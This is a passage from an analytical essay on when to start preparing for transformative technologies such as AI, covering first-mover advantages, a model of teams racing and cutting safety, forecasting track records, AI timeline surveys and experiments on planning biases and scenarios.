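A short delay matters more if the technology speeds up its own development or production. Suppose it can build more of itself, so that its owner's output doubles every year. A follower who starts one year later will have half the leader's output. If output doubles every month, the follower will have about one four-thousandth of the leader's output. The gap is even larger if each improvement shortens the time to the next, which is Ord's concern about AI systems that speed up AI research.

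Fast growth also leaves little time to respond after arrival. If a planner began an 8-year programme on the day the technology first worked, and the leader's output doubled every year, that output would be 256 times larger by the time the programme finished.

But growth of this kind slows when materials, energy or useful ideas run short. The follower can then catch up, unless the leader has used its advantage to prevent that, as a state might by destroying a rival's programme or seizing territory. Such a loss is permanent, so the hazard-rate rule applies. If the leader can do no lasting harm before others catch up, the newsvendor rule fits better and the case for a very early planning date is weaker.

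Evidence from business gives reason to doubt that leads usually last. Lieberman (2010), in *First Mover Advantage*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that a pioneering firm can keep its advantage only under at least one of four conditions:

- It can keep its technology to itself, through patents, secrecy or faster learning.
- It can take scarce resources before others do, although this seldom gives a large advantage in practice.
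- Its customers would find it costly to switch to another supplier.
- Its product becomes more useful as more people use it.

Followers can copy research that the pioneer paid for, wait to see which design works, and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, add that established leaders may be slow to adapt when circumstances change.

Early studies overstated pioneers' success because many of the firms they classed as pioneers had entered after the true pioneer failed. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Golder and Tellis used historical records to correct for this in 1993 and found that nearly half of market pioneers failed. In 2003, Boulding and Christen found that being first reduced long-term profits on average.

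Copying is often cheaper than inventing, but it can still be slow. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that, for 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, imitation took on average about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much. Competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within 4 years. At the average ratio, a follower that began only when the technology appeared would need about 7 years to copy what took the first mover 10. That delay may be tolerable for a drug company but disastrous for a state facing a new weapon. About one seventh of the products cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, in many cases because the innovator had specialised experience that was not in its patents.

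Business research and the argument about accelerating technology seem to disagree about whether fast progress helps the leader. Lieberman thinks it makes a lead harder to keep, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog the pioneer. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage when the third generation arrived. But everyone in the industry had access to that progress. If the leader's own technology produces most of the progress and the leader does not share it, followers have far fewer improvements to help them overtake the leader. So planners should ask whether outsiders could use the improvements as soon as the leader does. If so, the business evidence is a good guide, but otherwise a small lead could last or grow.

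### Cutting corners to win

Planning for a rival's early success can be self-defeating if it starts a race or makes an existing one more reckless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the temptation to neglect safety to finish first. They designed the model for AI but thought it could apply to other technologies that give the winner a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is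 large, capability matters much more than risk-taking.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

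s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. At that level, the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and less capable teams take more risk.

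The following table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Each percentage is the chance of a disaster. In these examples, the risk rises with more teams, more enmity and more information. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces it from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. More information can also reduce the risk. If skill and enmity are both low enough, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

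Information is dangerous mainly because a leader takes more risk when it learns that a rival is close. A false belief that a rival is close could have the same effect. If e is 1 and a team leads by 0.8, it accepts a 20% risk of disaster. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.2, it accepts an 80% risk. A team in the race that assumes rivals are close as a precaution may therefore make disaster more likely.

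The model shows how competition could make the winner more reckless, but not how much sooner the technology would arrive, because it contains no dates. Its teams also cannot leave the race. This partly explains why its results on information differ from those of Fudenberg and colleagues, in whose model firms save money by dropping out when they see that they cannot catch up. Better information about rivals is more likely to make a race less intense if the teams that are behind are willing to drop out.

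### Building the technology or defending against it

Planners can prepare by trying to build the technology first, or by making its arrival less harmful whoever builds it, through measures such as defences, monitoring and agreements between rivals. Trying to build it first makes the expected arrival earlier, which the other measures need not do.

Loury's model can estimate how much protection a planner would get from building first. A project's chance of winning within a given time is its share of the total hazard rate multiplied by the chance that at least one project succeeds in that time. Suppose a rival's project has a hazard rate of 2% and the planner has no project.

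| What happens | Anyone succeeds within 5 years | Rival is first within 5 years | Rival is ever first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner does not build | 9.5% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Planner builds at 2%, rival does not react | 18% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Planner builds at 2%, rival doubles to 4% | 26% | 17% | 67% |
| Planner builds at 20%, rival does not react | 67% | 6.1% | 9% |

Building a project with the same hazard rate as a rival's halves the chance that the rival will ever be first, but hardly changes the chance that it will be first within 5 years. If the rival reacts by doubling its own hazard rate, the chance of its early success nearly doubles. Even a project with ten times the rival's hazard rate reduces the chance of the rival's early success by only about a third, and it makes early arrival by someone very likely, which is a bad trade if the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands.

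These figures depend on constant hazard rates. A planner who already had a large lead, in a field where knowledge accumulates, might persuade rivals to give up. But for a planner worried mainly about the early tail, building first is a weak form of protection. It makes more sense if no defence is possible without the technology, the winner's advantage would last, and rivals would not speed up much in response. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) gave the importance of being first as one reason for the US government to fund molecular manufacturing, but an argument of that kind has to show more than that the technology could arrive early.

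Defences are easier to justify because many of them work whoever arrives first. For example, replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break does not require building one. Agreements can help with the race itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, which would reduce enmity or the number of competitors. Monitoring can give earlier warning and may show that a feared rival is not close.

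None of these measures is completely safe. A defence may look threatening if it lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation, and monitoring may make a race more reckless if it shows that two competitors are nearly level. Some defensive research requires building part of the technology, and rivals may not believe that the work will stop there. A government that wants early protection without a race should therefore start with measures that don't help it build the technology, and should make them easy for rivals to inspect.

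## How well arrival dates have been forecast

Errors in a forecast carry over to any planning date based on it. Forecasters may expect technologies too soon or too late on average, and they may also be too sure of their dates. An early planning date depends less on the average error than on how widely actual arrival dates scatter around the forecasts. This weakens an obvious objection to early preparation, that so many promised technologies came late or never.

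In the running example, preparation takes 8 years. Suppose the forecast is too early and every date in it should be 50% further away. The 10% point then moves from year 5 to year 7.5, and the median from year 20 to year 30. If a year of being unprepared after the technology arrives costs nine times as much as a year of being prepared before it arrives, the planner should still start today. If it costs three times as much, the start moves from year 2 to year 7. Suppose instead that the median of year 20 is right and the technology is certain to arrive within 3 years of it. The planner would then not need to start before year 9, whatever the costs.

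### Old lists of coming technologies

In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight reviewers judge the list, and they rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, meaning that the innovation had occurred by 2000. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that later reviewed the same book, considered Albright's method reasonable. If "very likely" meant a probability of 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

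About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributed this to computing's already steady trends in capability and cost by 1967, which forecasters could extend. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, noted that people still did not mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies. He thought electronics was the only large area in which someone projecting past trends from 1966 would have underestimated progress.

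Most of the errors on Kahn and Wiener's list were therefore innovations that had not arrived by the forecast date, but the scoring could hardly have detected innovations that arrived earlier than expected. A forecast of "by 2000" counts as correct whether the innovation arrived in 1970 or 1999, and innovations missing from the list are not counted at all.

Kott and Perconti (2018) got a better result with a similar design in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They counted a technology as available if any country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about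 information, such as those on sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical systems averaged 0.65.

Where a source had written that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed the statement to say that it would be, which made the forecast easier to get wrong. But they did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted. They regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. Almost all the statements they scored predicted that something would exist, so an early arrival could not make them wrong. A few predicted that something would not exist, such as electromagnetic guns on vehicles or aircraft.

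Forecasts that name a year are more informative because they can miss in either direction. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used such forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast passed if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. About 38% of forecasts for the next 10 years passed, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it.

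Even a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of arrival dates could have a pass rate almost as low as 14%. In the running example, the chance of arrival between years 14 and 26 is only 24%, so a forecaster who published the median as a single date would fail the test about three times in four. The 14% result suggests that real arrival dates more than a decade away are at least as uncertain as those in the running example. The case for an early planning date requires that much uncertainty.

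The even balance between early and late errors is less certain. An error can be measured in years only if the technology has arrived, so technologies that never came can easily drop out of such a comparison, making late errors look rarer than they were. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

The choice of grader can matter even more than the choice of cases. The futurist Ray Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 78%, while Luu, grading independently, put it at 7%.

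### Predictions of AI before AI

People often cite failed predictions of AI as an argument against planning for its early arrival. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' predictions contradicted one another and resembled earlier ones that had failed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

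Every prediction that had come due by 2012 was too early, but this was inevitable because the technology had not yet arrived. Predictions that are too late look cautious and can't be shown to be wrong until the technology arrives.

People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to say so in public. The few well-known predictions from before 1980 were for dates that have since passed. But in the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and his results suggest that most computer scientists of the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014. A database that counts his survey as one prediction, as Armstrong and Sotala's apparently did, makes it seem that researchers expected AI sooner than they did.

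### Milestones that came early

Tournaments avoid some of these problems because the organisers fix the questions and collect the probabilities in advance. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters. About half were experts and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

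The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that score in July 2025. Across this question and questions on three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 respectively. These results show no clear general bias towards early or late dates. The forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in software and overestimated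 it for large physical plant, which is roughly the pattern Kay saw in the forecasts of the 1960s.

One misjudgement about language models could have produced the errors on all four AI benchmarks, so they are not independent tests. But the Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel made a similar mistake. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the 2030 forecast has already been met.

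In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

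Forecasts improve as an event approaches, but perhaps too late to help a planner whose preparations take years. In March 2025, four months before the event, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was nearly right, at November 2025. The middle half of forecasts ran from June 2025 to August 2026. Only 15 people had answered, and the question required a publicly available model, which the tournament's question did not.

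Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose forecasts of distant dates to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

### Forecasts that keep moving

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median forecast as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

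AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey results in September 2026, when they were about 21 months old. The survey went to researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% of them replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

Some forecasts have moved later, as Kokotajlo's did while he was writing *AI 2027*. In August 2026, his group, the AI Futures Project, then reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The title of its November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), again gives 2027 as the likely year for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

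### How far apart current AI forecasts are

How a question defines the technology can change the forecast date as much as disagreement among forecasters does. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast was 2042 for machines doing every task and 2098 for automating every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys.

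The October 2023 round, which Korzekwa and colleagues reported, also gives the dates by which arrival has a 10% chance. These are more useful than medians when planning for an early arrival. The next table compares them with two other forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is one blogger's personal view, and the table includes it because it gives separate dates for a working system and for its wide use.

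| Forecast | What has to arrive | Early point | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korzekwa and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| Korzekwa and colleagues, October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 25% by 2039 | 2050 |
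| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 |

The institute's figures need adjusting before comparison with the rest because they are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Multiplying the institute's probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047.

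The 2022 tournament used yet another definition of advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median arrival date was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046, with a 90% range of 2029 to 2100. Experts answered different questions in the two exercises, so the four-year difference between their dates does not show that they moved their forecast back.

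The newest survey gives the earliest dates and has the weakest sample. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The survey defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That standard is much lower than outperforming the top tenth of professionals in every office job, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

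### Why a test score can be early and its effects late

A benchmark has clear questions, answers that are quick to check, and a pass mark, which can make steady progress come as a surprise. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI on more than 6,000 ordinary text-based tasks and found little sign of sudden jumps. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

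Such progress can leave jobs almost unchanged for some time. Suppose a job consists of ten such tasks, and the AI has to get all ten right without anyone checking. If it succeeds at each task 70% of the time, independently, it completes the job about 3% of the time. If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues project success rates between 88% and 97% by 2030 for work of minimally sufficient quality. The AI would then complete the job between 28% and about 74% of the time. Large effects could therefore lag well behind the test scores and then arrive rather quickly.

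Besides waiting for a technology to become reliable, organizations have to buy it, get permission to use it and train people to work with it. Astral Codex Ten estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, giving a 25% chance that it will take less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will take less than 10. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. People may also not want a technology that works. Kay's example was the automated grocery store, which was feasible by 1998.

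In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

Delays could also affect AI research, even though AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new method improved a model. In a pilot study it describes, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two.

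A planner therefore has to decide whether to prepare for the first capable system or for wide use. A labour ministry preparing for mass unemployment can usually add a delay to the date when AI could do the work. If the 25% chances from *My AI Opinions* are independent, they imply at least a 6% chance of wide use by the end of 2030, compared with a 25% chance of a capable system by 2027. A defence ministry worried about a rival using AI to break into its networks can't count on that delay, because one capable system may be enough. It should use the forecast for the first capable system, and recent benchmark surprises suggest that even those dates may still be too late.

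### Picking the early point

Even when planners agree on which arrival matters, the wording of a survey can change when they start. If being late costs nine times as much as being early, the newsvendor rule selects the date by which arrival has a 10% chance. That date was 2027 in answers about every task and 2037 in answers about every occupation. In October 2023, a planner who needed eight years to prepare would have had to start at once under the first wording, but could have waited until 2029 under the second. The medians were 69 years apart, but the start dates differed by only about six years.

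An early point taken from a single expert's forecast would be too late on average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts and about half to disagreement between experts. If that split holds for arrival dates, the combined distribution has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. The spread of the experts' medians is also too narrow, because it leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. A planner should pool the experts' full distributions and take the early point from the result.

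But pooling forecasts can hide a disagreement that affects the decision. The 2022 tournament included a question about early arrival, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, or average hazard rates of about 0.13% and 1.2% a year. If arrival would cause a single loss equal to the cost of 100 years of readiness, being ready is justified when the hazard rate is above 1% a year, so the experts' figure justifies it and the superforecasters' does not. If the loss equals the cost of 1,000 years of readiness, both figures justify it.

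The experts did better on the AI benchmarks, which is some reason to side with them here, but four related questions are weak evidence about a probability this small. It is safer to test how much an error would matter. Suppose the chance of arrival in the first 5 years of the running example is really 20% instead of 10%, and the chance in the next 5 is unchanged. If a year of being unready is three times as bad as a year of being ready too early, the planning date moves from year 10 to between years 6 and 7, and the planner should start today instead of in year 2. An adjustment of that size seems reasonable for a technology made mostly of software. For one that needs new factories or power plants, the record supports a later date but still leaves some chance of early arrival.

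## Experiments on scenarios, planning and false alarms

Even a good forecast helps only if planners choose a sensible date from it and other people still trust them when that date passes without the technology arriving. Researchers have tested how people make such choices, how scenarios affect their judgement, and how they respond to false alarms. Most of this work deals with shop stock, roads, ports and the weather, and almost none with transformative technologies.

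### Choosing a date from a known forecast

Under the newsvendor rule, the costs of being early and late determine which percentile of the forecast to plan for. *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) tested whether people choose the right percentile when they know the costs and the demand distribution. In the experiment, 34 MBA students at Duke University decided how many "wodgets" to stock in each of 30 rounds. One student's data was lost to a computer error. Wodgets sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency, and any left over were worthless. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

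For 15 rounds a wodget cost 3 francs, so each missed sale lost 9 francs of profit and each leftover wodget lost 3. The best order in these rounds was 225. For the other 15 rounds a wodget cost 9 francs, which reversed the two losses and made the best order 75. The students ordered an average of 177 in the first case, only about a third of the way from average demand (150) to the best order, and 134 in the second, only about a fifth of the way.

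The rounds with cheap wodgets resemble planning for a technology where a year of being unready is three times as bad as a year of being ready too soon. An order of 225 leaves a 25% chance of running out, while an order of 177 leaves a 41% chance. In the running example, a planner who accepted a 41% chance of being late would aim for year 16 instead of year 10 and start work in year 8 instead of year 2.

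The expected loss from that mistake is only about two years' worth of early readiness. The students' loss was also small, at 5% of expected profit. But if the cost ratio is 9:1 and the planner again moves only a third of the way from the median to the right percentile, the planner would aim for about year 14. Compared with starting today, the expected loss would be about 11 years' worth of early readiness. This is only an extrapolation, because Schweitzer and Cachon did not test a ratio this unequal.

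The students ordered too many of the expensive wodgets and lost 61% of the profit they could have expected, so they were not simply complacent about running out. By analogy, planners might prepare too early for a technology that does little harm to those who are late.

Neither practice nor teaching helped much. Average orders barely changed over the 15 rounds of each kind. Schweitzer and Cachon then recruited 44 students who had taken a two-hour class on this problem the year before. Those who faced the same range of demand ordered 187 and 142 on average. The rest faced demand between 901 and 1,200, where no order could lose money, and showed the same bias. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because it would reduce both orders.

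The students may have ordered this way because they started from average demand and adjusted too little, or because they wanted their order to be as close as possible to actual demand. Planners could easily choose dates for the second reason, since a date that turns out to be nearly right looks better in retrospect than one that was ten years early, even if the early date was the better choice given the costs.

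The result has held up well. *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 40 students each at Cornell and the University of Texas at Dallas. Orders averaged 196 and 131 at Cornell, and 178 and 135 at Dallas. The report also cites earlier work in which professional purchasing managers showed the same bias. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) reviewed 24 papers and found the pull towards average demand very stable, although whether it was stronger for cheap or expensive products depended on the experiment's design.

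More intensive practice may reduce the bias. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* reports laboratory experiments in which people made decisions in nearly continuous time. With enough experience, the bias shrank greatly and perhaps disappeared, apparently because people repeatedly saw the results of the same decision. Planners cannot watch the same technology arrive repeatedly, but they could practise on simulated arrivals.

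The participants in these experiments chose quantities, not dates, and knew the exact probabilities and costs. Real planners have to estimate both and may also face political pressure. But since people's choices drift towards the middle even when they know both, publishing the early tail alongside the median is probably not enough to make planners use it. It would be safer for them to agree on a cost ratio, calculate the percentile, and only then look up the date.

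### Scenarios and judgement

Scenario planners hope that imagining several futures will make people less sure of the one they expect, but the evidence is mixed. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that Schoemaker (1993) found that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, though he had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), who did have one, found that psychology undergraduates became more confident in their forecasts of matters such as world population after reading scenarios. Nobody could say how much confidence was justified in these studies, unlike in the wodget experiments, where the Duke students knew their exact odds.

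In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied decisions as well as beliefs. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves.

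Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where experts facing real decisions judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert gave an opinion in an online survey a few days before the workshop, then worked through one scenario in a group, and then heard how the other groups had judged the same investments in other scenarios. There was no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everybody.

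At a seaport, experts changed 70% of their 285 judgements about investments between the survey and the end of the workshop, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. The changes tended to match how useful the experts' group had found an investment in the scenario they worked through. After experts had worked through one scenario, 47% of all changed judgements were more favourable and 53% were less favourable. For investments that the group had found useful in that scenario, 63% of the changed judgements were more favourable, and for those it had found wasteful, 69% were less favourable.

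This result suggests that planning with a single early-arrival scenario may lead experts to favour the investments that suit it, even though reading a scenario gives them no evidence that it is likely. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same experts decided which investments suited the scenario and then reported their own opinions. Experts who had been certain of a judgement in the survey were much less likely to change it.

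The third workshop gives better support for using several scenarios. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of funding various kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% of choices, while the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. That shift would help a planner considering a staged plan, which leaves part of the preparation until later. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effect.

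### Stories that seem too likely

The case against scenarios is strongest when people use them to estimate probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension.

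The second figure should not be higher, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. The same arithmetic applies to long scenarios about technology, where extra detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%.

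The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts on Canada and Japan break broad possible futures into more specific scenarios and estimate the probability of each. The experts found support for so many scenarios that their probabilities, which should have totaled 1, added up to more. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise better forecasters, were more susceptible to this error.

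If the inflation were equal for all scenarios, a planner could correct it by dividing each probability by the total. But a team that writes only an early scenario may inflate only the probability of early arrival. In the running example, doubling the chance of arrival within 5 years without any new evidence about the technology would bring the planning date forward by more than 3 years at a cost ratio of 3:1.

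Scenarios can also make ordinary forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products. The researchers had generated the figures to vary randomly around a constant average of 125 for every product. One group saw only the figures, another also read mildly optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, and a third read strongly worded ones.

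| Group | Average forecast error, units | Expected total sales, units |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 units. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either, since students in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness above 4 out of 5.

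Strong scenarios did no more harm than mild ones, so this is not evidence against extreme scenarios in particular. The harm seems to have come from selective reading. When last week's demand was high, students apparently focused on the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one, and when it was low they did the reverse. For the steadier products, forecasts made without scenarios rose by about 11 units for every 10 units by which last week's demand exceeded the average, while forecasts made with scenarios rose by about 15. People reading scenarios about AI might similarly give too much weight to the latest impressive result or the latest disappointment.

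The design put scenarios at a disadvantage, however. The sales figures did not depend on any of the events in the stories, so paying attention to them could only make a forecast worse. In real planning, a supplier's failure or a technical breakthrough may change the outcome. The students were also forecasting one week ahead, and scenario planners do not claim to help with that.

Showing people opposite scenarios side by side may not be a good remedy. In two other experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a given scenario was true. Seeing an opposing scenario as well made the forecasts more extreme. An early-arrival story might therefore seem even more drastic beside one in which the technology takes a century.

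Planners may also be too optimistic about how long their own preparation will take. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Newby-Clark and others, in which people predicting how long a task would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. If preparation in the running example took 10 years instead of 8, a planner who started today would have a 25% chance of being late, not 19%. Scenarios in which the preparation overruns deserve as much attention as those in which the technology comes early.

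### Attaching questions to a scenario

Scenarios thus seem better at showing how a plan could fail than how likely it is to fail. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasting. Planners would write several scenarios and, for each one, a cluster of questions about events that would show within months or a few years whether the world was moving towards it. Forecasters would give probabilities for those events and keep them up to date.

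Suppose that in the running example forecasters give a certain component a 60% chance of working by year 1 if the technology will arrive by year 5, and a 20% chance otherwise. The chance of arrival by year 5 then rises from 10% to 25% if the component works by year 1, and falls to about 5% if it does not. The planner would learn nothing about whether arrival will be early by asking about an event that is equally likely in both futures, however important the event is.

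Combining scenarios with forecasts answers part of the criticism. Scenario writers no longer have to supply the probabilities, and forecasters with good records can check whether a vivid story has inflated them. But the people who choose the questions may still favour those that their preferred story suggests. Some important scenarios also give few early signs, especially if rivals keep their work secret. Scoblic and Tetlock argue for the combination but don't test whether it leads to better planning decisions. The record of forecasts also suggests that success with short-term questions is weak evidence of accuracy about distant dates.

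### When the date passes without the event

A planner in the running example who starts today will be ready in year 8. There is an 81% chance that the technology will not have arrived by then. If the planner has told everyone that it is coming by year 8, about four in five such announcements will look like false alarms.

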